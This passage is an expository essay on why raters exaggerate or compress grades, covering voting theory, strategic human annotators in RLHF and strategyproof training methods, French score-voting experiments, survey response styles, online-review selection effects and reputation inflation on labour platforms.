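If the result falls outside the scale, the rater reports the nearest end. Suppose four raters average 0.8 and a fifth thinks the right value is 0.6. The formula gives 5 × 0.6 − 3.2 = −0.2, so the fifth rater reports 0. The average becomes 0.64, compared with 0.76 if the rater had been honest.

If five raters' grades on a scale from 0 to 1 are averaged and four of them give 0.8, the fifth can bring the average to any value from 0.64 to 0.84. A fifth rater who wanted an average of 0.7 would report 0.3, which is neither honest nor extreme. The width of the achievable range is one divided by the number of raters. With a hundred raters and the others still at 0.8, it runs only from 0.792 to 0.802, and almost every rater whose target lies outside it reports 0 or 1.

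LeGrand applies this to five critics' ratings of the film *Videodrome*: 0.4, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.88. If all five keep adjusting their grades in response to one another, they settle at 0, 0.5, 1, 1 and 1. Four of the five grades are now at an end of the scale, though the lowest honest opinion was 0.4. The average barely changes, from 0.716 to 0.7. LeGrand proves that such a resting point always exists, and that the average is the same at every resting point for a given set of opinions. In this case, the exaggeration would hardly affect a website that publishes only the average, but it would remove much of what a developer could learn from the individual grades.

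Critics can gain from this kind of exaggeration only when they disagree. If all five had wanted 0.6 and reported 0.6, none could have gained by changing their grade.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) applies the same reasoning to RLHF. In its example, three people rate a chatbot's response from 0 to 10. Two give it a 6, and the third thinks it deserves a 3. If the third rater honestly reports 3, the average is 5. Reporting 0 instead lowers the average to 4, which is closer to the rating they think is right.

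### What a median prevents and what it costs

The median of the three grades in that example is 6 whether the dissenting rater reports 3 or 0. A rater whose opinion is below the median cannot lower it by reporting a lower grade, because the median depends only on how many grades lie on each side of it. Reporting a grade above the median can only raise it, moving it further from the rater's opinion. The same holds in reverse for raters above the median, and a rater who agrees with it has no reason to exaggerate. Honesty is therefore always a best choice when the number of raters is odd, but the usual practice of averaging the two middle grades when the number is even restores the incentive to exaggerate. LeGrand suggests fixes such as picking one of the two at random.

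The median's main drawback is that it may not reflect the grades of almost half the raters. In LeGrand's example, the grades 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1 have a median of 0 and an average of 0.4. The median is also less precise than the average when everyone is honest. With many unrounded ratings and normally distributed errors, it keeps about 64% of the information, the same as a well-placed thumbs up or down. On a coarse scale, the median creates more ties. Three grades from 1 to 5 can produce 13 different averages but only five different medians.

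LeGrand instead proposes collecting honest opinions and having a computer adjust everyone's grades strategically until they stop changing, then publishing the average. Raters cannot gain by misreporting their opinions, because the computer already exaggerates as much as is useful to them. For the grades 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, this method gives 0.4, so the two raters in the minority still affect the result.

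The guarantees hold only for raters whose sole aim is to bring the published number closer to their own. A rater who wants answer A to beat answer B can still gain by exaggerating, so medians don't remove the incentive when a developer uses them to compare outputs. Suppose the other two raters give A a 3 and a 5, and give B a 4 and a 5. The third rater's honest grades are 4 for A and 3 for B, which leaves both medians at 4. If the third rater raises A's grade to 5, A's median rises to 5 and A wins.

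### How AI training combines people's judgements

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, caution that elections and RLHF differ in ways that can affect how results from voting theory apply. One obvious difference is that an election collects thousands of grades for the same few candidates, whereas an AI output may have only one or two raters. With one rater, a median offers no protection against exaggeration, because it is whatever that person reports. But a lone rater also has nobody to outweigh, so if they want the recorded grade to match their opinion, LeGrand's formula gives the honest grade.

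A reward model changes this because it generalises from thousands of pooled judgements. It combines one person's 2 for a long-winded answer with other people's 4s for other long-winded answers. A rater who thinks everyone else is too fond of long answers therefore has the same reason as the dissenting rater in Conitzer and colleagues' example to report a 1. Whether the exaggeration has any effect depends on the training formula.

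A model trained to minimise squared errors learns to predict the average rating of similar answers, so extreme ratings shift its predictions most. Minimising absolute errors would make it predict the median instead, which extreme ratings affect less. With graded preferences, a rater can gain influence by always picking "significantly better" if the training formula uses the strength of the preference, as one tried for Llama 2 does.

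Raters gain nothing by overstating the strength of a preference under the standard formula, so binarisation has the side benefit of removing this reason to exaggerate. If raters know that the developer will ignore strength and they still choose only the end positions, they are probably not doing so strategically.

Raters can still gain by lying about which output they prefer. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) restates a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that standard RLHF effectively ranks outputs by the Borda count, a voting rule in which an option earns a point each time a voter prefers it to another option. In the paper's example, two people rank three colours red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins although a majority likes blue best.

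Suppose two of the three blue supporters claim to prefer green to red. Red drops to 5 points, green rises to 4, and blue wins with 6. Their lie does not involve the ends of any scale and would not show up in a histogram of grades. They also need to know that red is the rival to beat, which they may not.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats annotators as strategic once they understand how the developer combines their answers. Conitzer and colleagues accept that ignorance of the voting rule or of other people's preferences may weaken the incentive to answer strategically, but they compare relying on that ignorance to relying on secrecy for computer security. A rater who wants one of two answers to win can use both ends of the scale without knowing anything about the other raters, but one who wants to pull an average towards their honest rating has to guess whether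 the others' ratings are higher or lower.

### Which raters have a reason to exaggerate

Paid annotators often have no stake in which answer wins. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, observes that in some projects their role appears to be extending the designers' preferences to cases the designers have no time to judge. An annotator who follows a company's guidelines in this way is closer to a clerk applying a rule than to a voter. In the other two roles Coyne describes, annotators provide evidence or have authority of their own. Voting theory fits best when annotators have authority and disagree about how to use it.

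Many annotators may not have a settled view to promote either. When *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* removed highly inconsistent annotators from the data, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings shifted by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Someone who wants a particular result should push in the same direction each time, so strategy is a poor explanation for raters who contradict themselves.

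Payment can give raters an incentive to match one another. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that labellers may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated, and describes payment schemes meant to elicit truthful answers when there is no correct answer to check against. One such scheme, output agreement, rewards raters for giving the same answer as someone else. It works well if raters expect others to see what they see. But if an annotator thinks an answer deserves a 3, expects a colleague to give it a 4, and gets a bonus only for an exact match, the annotator should report a 4. Agreement checks therefore push grades towards the usual grade, which would cause ceiling compression if that grade is a 5 and clustering in the middle if it is a 3. They discourage endpoint collapse unless raters expect one another to use the ends of the scale.

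Ordinary users are more likely to care how a chatbot behaves because they have to use it, but each has very little influence. If a developer averages 10,000 ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, a user who reports 0 instead of 0.5 lowers the average by 0.00005. The extreme-grade theorem still applies, since it concerns the direction of the incentive and not its size, but even a slight preference for honesty would outweigh a gain this small.

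*Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that most research on incentives in AI feedback assumes that the annotators are contracted professionals. It proposes using known differences in quality between models to weight each user's choices. This should help identify users who click at random, but it would be less useful against a strategic user, who may well recognise the better model's answers and exaggerate only on the topics they care about.

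Organised groups are the closest match to strategic voters. Their members care about the result, can agree on which way to push, and can concentrate on a topic with few other ratings. Suppose 200 people report 0 when they think an answer deserves 0.5. This lowers the average by 0.01 if there are 10,000 ratings, but by 0.2 on a political topic with only 500 ratings, including theirs. A developer has better grounds to suspect strategy when extreme grades appear only on contested topics, and mainly from people who arrived together, than when they appear everywhere.

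### Protecting training from strategic raters

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who want the trained system to serve their own preferences. Each rater compares pairs of outputs, and the developer tries to maximise the raters' average satisfaction. A method is strategyproof if no rater can ever do better by misreporting their preferences. The paper shows that two existing methods for learning from people with different preferences are not strategyproof.

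One of its examples has two raters and two features, which could be brevity and warmth. The first rater values only brevity, and the second values only warmth. Answer A has 0.5 of each feature, and answer B has 0.75 of brevity and no warmth. If both raters are honest, A has a total value of 1 and B has 0.75, so the system learns to give A. But if the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity, A's reported total falls to 0.5 while B's stays at 0.75, and the system switches to B. The first rater's satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second's falls from 0.5 to zero. The first rater can do this without extreme grades by consistently rejecting warm answers in ordinary two-way comparisons.

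In the worst case, a single strategic rater can make the trained system almost arbitrarily bad for the group. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with $k$ raters, no strategyproof method, meaning one that gives raters no incentive to misreport, can guarantee more than $1/k$ of the best achievable satisfaction. With ten raters, the guarantee is at most a tenth of the optimum, although typical cases could be much better. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result about elections with three or more options. Under the version they use, a strategyproof rule either follows one fixed voter or only ever chooses between two fixed options.

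One compromise is to fit a separate reward model for each rater and take the median of the raters' values for each feature, with a cautious allowance for estimation error. The most a rater can gain by lying then shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of pairs that rater judges. The system also approaches the best possible one as the numbers of raters and comparisons both increase.

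These guarantees hold only if every rater's preferences are a weighted sum of known features and the system can produce any combination of those features within fixed limits. The second condition fails if, for example, answers cannot be both very short and very thorough. Each rater must also judge a wide enough range of outputs for the developer to estimate that rater's preferences separately, which is difficult when thousands of users contribute a few clicks each. The results are mathematical, and the paper does not test how often real raters try to manipulate training.

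Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, treat each choice the deployed system will face as a separate vote between two options. They prevent exaggeration by counting only which option each person prefers, not how strongly. They also consider picking one person at random and following that person's preferences, which gives nobody a reason to lie. Like Kleine Buening and colleagues, they assume preferences are weighted sums of features.

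Counting only which option each person prefers, and not how strongly, can lead to a worse choice. Suppose two people prefer A by 1 point each and a third prefers B by 10 points. A majority vote picks A, although B is better by 8 points in total. Adding up honest grades would pick B. But if the scale stops at 10, the two supporters of A have a reason to claim 10 points each, and A would then win by 20 points to 10. Grades improve the choice only if raters with weak preferences report them honestly.

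## Field experiments: the grades voters gave

Voters in a large score election who want as much influence as possible should use only the top and bottom grades. French researchers tested whether people do this by setting up experimental ballots next to the official ones at the 2012 and 2017 presidential elections. People who had just voted could also grade the same candidates on a scale. Few of those who did used only the top and bottom grades.

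### The 2012 experiment

Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues (2018) report the first experiment in *How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting*. Evaluative voting is another name for score voting. On 22 April 2012, 2,340 of the 4,319 people who voted at five polling stations agreed to take part. Each participant marked which of the ten candidates they approved of, then graded all ten on a scale that depended on where they voted. Voters graded from 0 to 2 in Saint-Étienne, from −1 to 1 in the small town of Louvigny, and in Strasbourg from 0 to 20, the scale French schools use.

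Each town had its own scale, so an apparent difference between scales could be a difference between towns. The researchers tried to correct for this by weighting ballots so that participants' official votes matched the national result. They could include only the 1,294 people who had reported their official vote, and some weights were large. So few Strasbourg participants supported the far-right candidate Marine Le Pen that each of her supporters' ballots there counted 4.67 times.

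The approval ballots offer a check on the grades. A voter who approves of A but not of B, yet gives B the higher grade, has contradicted themselves. This happened on 3.8% of ballots in Saint-Étienne, 3.4% in Louvigny and 8.9% in Strasbourg. Most of the contradictions in Strasbourg were mild, such as a slightly higher grade for a candidate the voter had not approved of.

The short scales look better here partly because they produce more ties, which don't count as contradictions between a voter's grades and approvals. On the three-grade scales, almost a third of the consistent ballots gave the same grade to an approved candidate and an unapproved one, compared with 9% on the 0–20 scale. These voters saw a difference between the two candidates, since they approved of only one, and the researchers take the ties as a sign that three grades may be too few.

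Twenty-one grades were probably too many. About two thirds of the grades in Strasbourg were 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20, and the researchers suggest that nine grades would suit most voters better. But the grades did not collapse to the endpoints. About 42% were 0, which includes candidates the voter left blank, under 3% were 20, and the other 55% were in between. The pooled grades have an entropy of about 3.3 bits, compared with about 0.8 bits for the approval ballots, because voters approved of only 2.58 candidates on average (Baujard, Igersheim and colleagues, 2014, *Who's Favored by Evaluative Voting*). Some of the difference must be noise, as the contradictory ballots show.

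Voters also seem to have stretched their grades to fit the longer scale. When the researchers merged the 21 grades into three equal bands, the bands held 60%, 23% and 17% of the grades given, close to the 61%, 22% and 17% for the three grades of the 0–2 scale.

### Negative labels

In 2012, voters used the scales 0, 1, 2 and −1, 0, 1 differently, although both have three grades and adding 1 to every grade on the second should make them interchangeable. After that adjustment, the average grade was 46% higher on the scale with a negative label (0.82) than on the other (0.56).

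Part of this gap is an artefact of how the researchers counted blanks. They treated a blank as 0, which is the middle grade on the −1 to 1 scale and the bottom grade on the 0–2 scale, so a skipped candidate did one point better in Louvigny than in Saint-Étienne. Blanks can't explain why some candidates also received more top grades on the −1 to 1 scale. The Green candidate, Eva Joly, got the top grade from 8% of voters on the 0–2 scale and 20% on the −1 to 1 scale. The only positive grade on the −1 to 1 scale is also the highest, so voters who want to give a candidate some support have to give the top grade.

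*Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting* (Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon, 2021) describes a better test, run during the first round of the 2017 election. The researchers counted every blank as the lowest grade, told voters so, and assigned ballots at random within each town. In Strasbourg, 1,016 participants received one of four scales. The table gives average grades for four of the eleven candidates, with 1 added to every grade on the scales that start at −1. The last row is the plain average over all eleven.

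| Candidate | 0 to 2 | −1 to 1 | 0 to 3 | −1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emmanuel Macron (centrist, the eventual winner) | 1.01 | 1.11 | 1.37 | 1.40 |
| Benoît Hamon (Socialist) | 1.09 | 1.28 | 1.48 | 1.74 |
| Marine Le Pen (far right) | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Jacques Cheminade (little known) | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| All eleven candidates | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.89 |

The negative label still raised grades, by 27% with three grades and 20% with four. Both increases are smaller than the 46% found in 2012. This is consistent with blanks having inflated the earlier figure, but the candidates and many of the voters were also different.

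Minor candidates gained the most when the lowest grade was −1 instead of 0. Voters who did not support Cheminade were often willing to give him a 0 when it was the lowest grade, but reluctant to give him a −1. They were not reluctant to give Le Pen a −1, and Le Pen's scores did not change significantly. The effect is hard to correct because it helps candidates whom voters barely know relative to those they firmly reject. In 2012, Le Pen came fifth on the 0–2 scale and eighth on the scale from −1 to 1.

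### How many ballots used only the ends

The 2017 researchers tested longer scales in Hérouville-Saint-Clair, a town in Normandy, where 661 people filled in an approval ballot. The researchers also gave 350 of them, chosen at random, a scale from 0 to 3, and the other 311 a scale from 0 to 5.

| | 0 to 3 | 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ballots with only end grades, all eleven candidates | 11.7% | 4.5% |
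| Ballots with only end grades, five major candidates | 18% | 8.7% |
| Ballots that used the full range | 83.5% | 65% |

The second row is the fairer test of the theory because it covers only the five major candidates. A middle grade for a candidate who cannot win doesn't affect the result, so even a fully strategic voter might give one to Cheminade. Among the major candidates, at most 18% of voters on the shorter scale and 9% on the longer one used only the highest and lowest grades. Some of them may simply have had extreme opinions.

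These percentages make middle grades look more common than they were, because a ballot with one middle grade counts the same as a ballot with many. The breakdown by candidate implies that roughly a quarter of all grades on the 0–3 scale were a 1 or a 2, and roughly a third on the 0–5 scale were from 1 to 4. Most grades were at one end of the scale, usually the bottom, since voters approved of fewer than one candidate in four.

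The middle grades separated voters whom an approval ballot lumps together. Of those who approved of Macron, 44% gave him a middle grade on the 0–3 scale and 73% did on the 0–5 scale. Of those who did not approve of him, 40% gave him more than a 0 on the 0–3 scale and 45% did on the 0–5 scale. The totals hardly differed between ballots. On average, voters approved of 23% of candidates, and put 22% in the upper half of the 0–3 scale and 23% in the upper half of the 0–5 scale. Binarising these grades at the midpoint would have left the approval totals almost unchanged but erased the difference between lukewarm and enthusiastic supporters.

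It is harder to tell how reliable those finer distinctions are, because nobody graded the same candidates twice on the same scale. The experiments therefore did not measure how often a voter who gave a 3 would have given a 4 on another day.

### Unused top grades and unequal influence

Voters departed from the theory in two ways. Some gave middle grades, and 16% of voters on the 0–3 scale and 35% on the 0–5 scale did not use the full range. Nearly everyone gave at least one 0, so the voters who did not use the full range were those who withheld the top grade, even from their favourite.

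Baujard and colleagues consider two models of honest grading. In one, voters give their best candidate the top grade and their worst the bottom grade, and space the rest between. In the other, voters measure everyone against imaginary perfect and terrible candidates, so a weak field gets low grades. A third of the voters on the longer scale cannot have followed the first model. The researchers conclude that many voters were expressing how closely each candidate matched their views, rather than trying to affect the result.

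Rounding may account for some of the difference between the two scales. A voter who thinks their favourite is 85% of the way to perfect would round 2.55 up to a 3 on the shorter scale and 4.25 down to a 4 on the longer one. The voter's opinion is the same on both ballots, but the second doesn't use the full range.

Either way, such voters have less influence, because only the gap between two candidates' grades counts. On the 0–5 scale, a voter who gives 3 to one candidate and 0 to a rival has 60% of the influence of a voter who gives 5 and 0. If three voters give their candidate 3 and the rival 0, two opponents who give the rival 5 and that candidate 0 outvote them by 10 points to 9.

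A voter can lose much more by leaving the top of the scale unused than by grading a compromise candidate honestly. In the earlier three-candidate example, giving the compromise candidate an honest middle grade lost only 5% to 7% of the possible gain. Shrinking the whole ballot to 60% of the range loses a further 40% of the remaining gain.

Baujard and colleagues see this inequality as a reason to avoid long scales in a democracy. They also quote Sylvain Spinelli, the head of a French association that campaigns for score voting, who compares using a narrow range of grades to "abstaining just a bit". That is a reasonable defence if voters know what they are giving up. But Spinelli concedes that some may confuse voting with marking schoolwork, where a teacher has no reason to prefer extreme grades, and those voters have not chosen to abstain.

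### Why polarising candidates still drew bottom grades

Le Pen and the conservative François Fillon received few middle grades in 2017. On either scale, only 7% of voters who did not approve of Le Pen gave her a grade between the lowest and the highest. For Fillon, the figure was 9% on the shorter scale and 16% on the longer one. Baujard and colleagues call such candidates polarising, meaning people who don't approve of them reject them outright.

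Le Pen stood out for how strongly voters rejected her. Her supporters were not unusually fervent. On the 0–3 scale, 46% of those who approved of her gave her a middle grade, about the same as for Macron, though that figure is based on only about 40 people.

In 2012 the same kind of opinion produced grades that peaked at both ends of the scale. Le Pen's grades on the 0–2 scale were 60% zeros, 13% ones and 27% twos, and those of the outgoing president, Nicolas Sarkozy, had a similar pattern. The centrist François Bayrou had 35%, 39% and 26%. The same people graded all three politicians on the same ballot, so a habit of avoiding the middle cannot explain Le Pen's and Sarkozy's distributions. Strategy is unlikely to explain the contrast in 2017, because Macron was at least as serious a contender as Le Pen, yet 40% of those who did not approve of him gave him a middle grade on the 0–3 scale.

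### Would voters exaggerate if the grades counted?

The participants had no practical reason to exaggerate. *Some annoying grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting* (Baujard, Lebon and Igersheim, 2019) reproduces a letter to voters in Crolles, another town that took part in 2017, explaining that the test has no effect on the official result. The 2012 team asked people to treat the experiment as a real vote, but its outcome had no practical effect.

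The participants were also volunteers. Between 54% and 56% of the people who voted at these polling stations took part, and conservatives were under-represented in 2012. Assigning ballots at random makes the comparison between scales fair within that group, but people who volunteer to spend extra time on an unfamiliar voting rule may enjoy expressing themselves more than other voters do.

Voters had little practice with the rule and little information about who would be ahead under it. François Allisson and Nicolas Brisset argued that the information available to voters limited what the 2012 experiment could establish. In *Vote par approbation, vote par note* (2014), Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues replied with five points qualifying that claim. Missing information could explain why voters graded a compromise candidate honestly, but not why a voter would give a favourite only 3 out of 5, since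 giving a favourite full marks is the best strategy whatever the polls predict.

Laboratory elections can give participants a stake by paying them according to who wins. In *Individual Behavior under Evaluative Voting* (Baujard, Igersheim and colleagues, 2016), participants paid this way used the different scales in similar ways, unlike the voters of 2012. Behaviour that was not strictly rational was very common at the polling stations, but it also appeared in the laboratory, where a wish to express political feelings is a less obvious explanation. According to the 2019 slides, the comparison showed more middle grades in real elections than in controlled ones. Payment therefore seems to reduce middle grades without eliminating them, though the laboratory's imaginary candidates may also arouse weaker feelings than real ones.

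*Strategic, Sincere, and Heuristics Voting under Four Election Rules*, which reports another set of laboratory experiments, found that rational-choice theory predicted approval votes very well but votes in two-round elections poorly. The researchers concluded that people are strategic as long as the calculation is not too demanding. Experienced score voters might therefore learn to exaggerate first on their best and worst candidates, where the calculation is easiest. Baujard and colleagues also write that if a country adopted score voting, parties and the media would discuss how to use it, and strategic grading would probably become more common.

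Binding elections offer little evidence so far. According to the 2014 paper, no official election was known to have used score or approval voting. Some elections for several seats have elements of these methods. In Germany and Luxembourg, voters can give several points to one candidate, and in Latvia they can cross out a name on their chosen party's list, leave it alone or add a plus. Leaving a name alone gives that candidate the middle grade by default, so a tally of middle grades would mix judgement with indifference. A 2022 foreword to the 2014 paper mentions a further round of voting experiments that year, which could test whether the results hold.

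### What carries over to people who grade AI outputs

Because the participants had nothing at stake, these experiments are weaker evidence about elections, but the participants are more like paid annotators. People evidently don't automatically use only the endpoints of a scale when nothing depends on their grades. The French voters had no incentive and no supervision, and around nine in ten of those in Hérouville used at least one middle grade.

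The experiments provide much less evidence about low-effort rating. Participants volunteered and graded ten or eleven candidates once, after a campaign in which they had weeks to form opinions. An annotator may be paid to grade hundreds of unfamiliar answers in a row. The voters also saw all the candidates on one page, which makes it easier to keep grades consistent than when answers arrive one at a time. For these reasons, neither the 11.7% nor the 4.5% is a sound estimate for annotators.

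Raters can still have unequal influence without strategic grading or an election. If one rater uses grades from 1 to 5 and another only from 2 to 4, the first has twice as much effect on the gap between two answers' averages when the two raters disagree about which answer is better. Stretching each rater's grades to fill the scale would equalise their influence, but it would also turn a 3 into a 5 for someone who had seen only mediocre answers and graded them accordingly. A developer can avoid the problem by converting each rater's grades into preferences that record only which answer got the higher grade, so that a 4 against a 2 counts as much as a 5 against a 1.

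## Surveys and online reviews: habit, effort and social pressure

Ratings can cluster at one or both ends of a scale even when raters aren't being strategic. Research on questionnaires helps explain how this might happen with paid annotators, and research on online reviews is relevant to chatbot users, who may rate an answer only when it delights or annoys them.

### The habit of choosing the ends

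Extreme response style is a habit of choosing the ends of a scale whatever the question is about. Survey researchers usually measure it by asking many unrelated questions and counting how often each person picks an end. The questions have to be unrelated because someone who strongly agrees with ten statements about recycling may just have strong views about recycling.

The questions also have to be numerous. Suppose a person picks an end of the scale 30% of the time in the long run. Over ten questions, chance alone can easily move that figure by 29 percentage points in either direction, so the person might seem to pick an end 59% of the time. Over 40 questions, the margin shrinks to about 14 points.

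People who favour the ends of the scale in one survey tend to do so again months later and on other topics. It is hard to say how common this habit is, because people differ by degree and any cut-off for calling someone an extreme responder is arbitrary.

This habit doesn't depend on what people are rating, so it should affect grades of AI outputs as much as answers about politics. It is also one of the easier causes of compression to detect in paid annotation. If a developer assigns outputs to annotators at random, everyone gets a similar mix of good and bad ones, so an annotator who uses the ends of the scale twice as often as colleagues probably has a different rating style. This check doesn't work for a user who has rated only three answers and chose which ones to rate.

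### Answering with little effort

To answer a survey question carefully, people have to understand it, search their memory, combine what they find into a judgement and match that judgement to one of the options. Many take shortcuts, which survey researchers call satisficing. In the mild form, they go through all four steps carelessly, and in the strong form they skip the search and the judgement. Satisficing is more likely when the question is hard, when people lack the ability or motivation to answer it, and towards the end of a long questionnaire.

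To save effort, people choose the first option that seems reasonable, agree with whatever statement they read, say "don't know", or give a whole list of different things the same grade. The last of these matters most for rating scales. The repeated grade could be anywhere on the scale, so this habit doesn't necessarily push ratings to the endpoints. A hurried rater may give everything a 3 if 3 is labelled "average", or a 5 if 5 stars is the usual grade for anything acceptable.

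People who put in little effort could still give grades at both ends of the scale if they quickly decide whether something is good or bad and click the matching end. An annotator who checks only whether the final line of a mathematical solution is correct might do this. The grades would be accurate about the final line, but the annotator would not have noticed whether the reasoning was clear.

Researchers look for low effort in runs of identical grades, implausibly fast answers and failures on questions with an obvious right answer. A run of identical grades is weaker evidence of low effort when most of the outputs deserve the same grade. Someone who uses five grades equally often has about a one in two million chance of giving ten unrelated outputs the same grade. But if 90% of the outputs deserve a 5, a perfectly careful rater has about a 35% chance of giving ten 5s in a row. Speed is ambiguous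 too, since experienced raters may be fast because they are good at the task.

Low-effort rating also affects feedback on AI outputs, because long answers take minutes to read and check, and payment by the task rewards people who skip the reading. How much this distorts the data depends on how many people rate each output. If a fifth of the raters give everything a 4, the difference between two outputs' average grades shrinks by a fifth, but with enough raters the better output still gets the higher average. With one rater per output, a terrible answer that reaches one of those raters is recorded as a 4.

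### Who chooses to write a review

Amazon ratings typically form a J shape, with many 5s, a smaller group of 1s and few ratings in between. Much of this pattern may come from people with middling opinions never posting reviews, though it resembles scale compression.

Selection affects online reviews in two stages. People mostly buy things they expect to like, so many potential low grades are never given. Buyers with strong opinions are then more likely to post a review. When researchers asked everyone in an experiment to review the same music CD, the grades had a single peak, although the CD's Amazon reviews had the usual J shape.

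Karaman (2021), in *Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions*, expresses the second stage as a formula. If $\alpha_s$ is the share of customers whose private grade is $s$, $p_s$ is the chance that one of them posts it, and $\bar{p}$ is the average chance of posting among all customers, then

$$\text{share of posted reviews with grade } s = \alpha_s \times \frac{p_s}{\bar{p}}$$

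Suppose 10,000 chatbot users judge an answer on a scale from 1 to 5, and 10% think it deserves a 1, 20% a 2, 40% a 3, 20% a 4 and 10% a 5. Users who would give it a 1 or a 5 post a rating 5% of the time, those who would give it a 2 or a 4 do so 1% of the time, and those who would give it a 3 do so 0.5% of the time. The developer then receives 50 ratings of 1, 20 each of 2, 3 and 4, and 50 of 5. Of these ratings, 62.5% are a 1 or a 5, even though only 20% of users held an extreme opinion and everyone who posted used the scale as intended.

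Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020), in *The polarity of online reviews*, compared more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms. They measured the share of reviews at the two ends of the scale, which would be 40% if people used five grades equally often. More than two thirds of the platforms exceeded that figure, including Amazon and Airbnb. The beer site RateBeer and the film sites MovieLens and Netflix averaged under 30%. The J shape is therefore common but not universal. The exceptions are sites where people tend to rate many things. The number of reviews per reviewer, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 39% of the variation between platforms.

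Platforms differ in many other ways, so the comparison within Yelp is more persuasive. For the same restaurants, 57% of ratings from infrequent reviewers were a 1 or a 5, compared with 36% from frequent reviewers. Schoenmueller and colleagues argue that frequent reviewers are less selective about what they review. *Reviewing Experts' Restraint from Extremes and Its Impact on Service Providers* (2020) offers a rival explanation as its main hypothesis, that expertise in reviewing makes people hold back from extreme ratings. Response style could also contribute if people who prefer extreme ratings review less often.

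An experiment by Schoenmueller and colleagues avoids both problems. They asked some students to review the last restaurant they had visited, and others to review one they had already reviewed or would be most likely to review. Another group did the same with books. Students who reviewed their latest experience mostly gave a 4, while those who picked their own subject favoured the ends of the scale. Because the instructions were assigned at random, neither expertise nor habit can explain the difference.

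Selection also makes the average less useful. Schoenmueller and colleagues asked 146 online workers to grade every song they recognised from a list. The workers' average grades explained 17% of the variation in the songs' sales ranks on Amazon, while Amazon's own average grades explained 0.4%. Both percentages are imprecise because the comparison covers only 39 songs, but the workers' grades tracked sales more closely even though the workers may not have been typical of Amazon's music customers. The researchers advise shoppers to pay more attention to the number of reviews than to the grades, according to Columbia Business School's *Why online reviews are mainly positive*.

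### What happens when a company asks for reviews

Karaman could observe opinions that never became public, because a hotel group had surveyed its guests privately on a scale from 1 to 10. The group then invited a random quarter of respondents to post a public review. Among those not invited, the guests who had privately given a 4 or less made up 5% of the group but wrote 10% of its reviews, so they were about twice as likely to post as the average uninvited guest.

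An invitation made everyone more likely to post, especially people with moderate opinions. The public grades became more representative, though people with extreme opinions still posted more than their share. However, invited and uninvited reviews overstated guests' average satisfaction by the same amount, because without invitations the extra reviews at the high and low ends had partly cancelled out. A developer who watches only the average rating could therefore miss a large change in who is rating.

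Even the private grades came from a self-selected group, since only about 2% of guests answered the survey. Karaman's figures measure only the selection between the survey and the review, so total selection could be larger.

This mechanism can affect ratings of AI outputs whenever users choose which answers to rate. The first stage also has a counterpart, because people who find a chatbot useless stop using it and therefore stop rating it. Annotators who must grade every output they receive cannot select in this way, so a J shape in their grades needs another explanation. Developers can reduce selection among users by asking them to rate randomly chosen answers, but the answers they skip may still differ from those they rate.

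### Reluctance to harm the person rated

Grades can also rise because raters know that a low grade would harm the person they are rating. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) studied a large online labour market where employers hire people for tasks such as programming and data entry, then grade them from 1 to 5. The average grade rose from 3.74 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of perfect grades rose from 33% to 85%. The version published in 2022 reports rising averages in five marketplaces.

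Filippas and colleagues tested whether grades rose because workers improved. They trained a model on comments from the platform's early years to predict an employer's grade from the written comment. Between 2006 and 2016, actual grades rose by 0.90, from 3.96 to 4.86, but the grades predicted from the comments reached only 4.25. The researchers attribute the 0.61 difference, or 68% of the rise, to lower standards. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

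The 68% figure is uncertain. It is too low if written praise has also become inflated, which the researchers consider likely, and too high if comments only partly reveal satisfaction, because the model would then underestimate a real improvement. An earlier version of the paper, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), attributed at least 35% to 45% of the rise to lower standards.

Better evidence comes from a period when the platform also asked employers privately whether they would hire the worker again. It promised not to show their answers to workers or other employers.

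| Would you hire this worker again? | Share of employers | Of these, gave more than 4.75 stars in public |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely yes | 65.7% | 95.7% |
| Probably yes | 19.4% | 71.3% |
| Probably not | 8.3% | 34.3% |
| Definitely not | 6.6% | 15.7% |

About 15% of employers would rather not have hired the worker again, and roughly a quarter of those still gave a public grade in the top band. Satisfied employers almost never gave bad grades. Public grades were still somewhat informative, because unhappy employers gave top grades far less often than happy ones. But the top band held about 81% of all grades and included both enthusiastic and lukewarm employers. Over the nine months in which the platform collected a private numerical score, that score fell while public grades for the same jobs rose.

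### Why employers withheld low grades

Filippas and colleagues explain this with a simple model. An employer who has had a bad experience hides it if

$$b \leq c\,\Delta w$$

Here $b$ is the benefit the employer gets from telling the truth, $\Delta w$ is the pay the worker loses because of a bad grade, and $c$ is the fraction of that loss the employer bears through guilt, complaints or lost cooperation. If a bad grade costs the worker 100 dollars and the employer bears a tenth of that, the employer will grade honestly only if telling the truth is worth more than 10 dollars to them.

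The model has only two grades, so it leaves out part of the researchers' explanation. Once nearly everyone gets a 5, a 4 starts to look like a warning, and an employer who doesn't want to harm a worker has to give a 5 too. Quartz's *Good luck leaving your Uber driver less than five stars* describes a Lyft driver who posted a guide to the stars for passengers, in which four stars meant "This driver sucks, fire him slowly".

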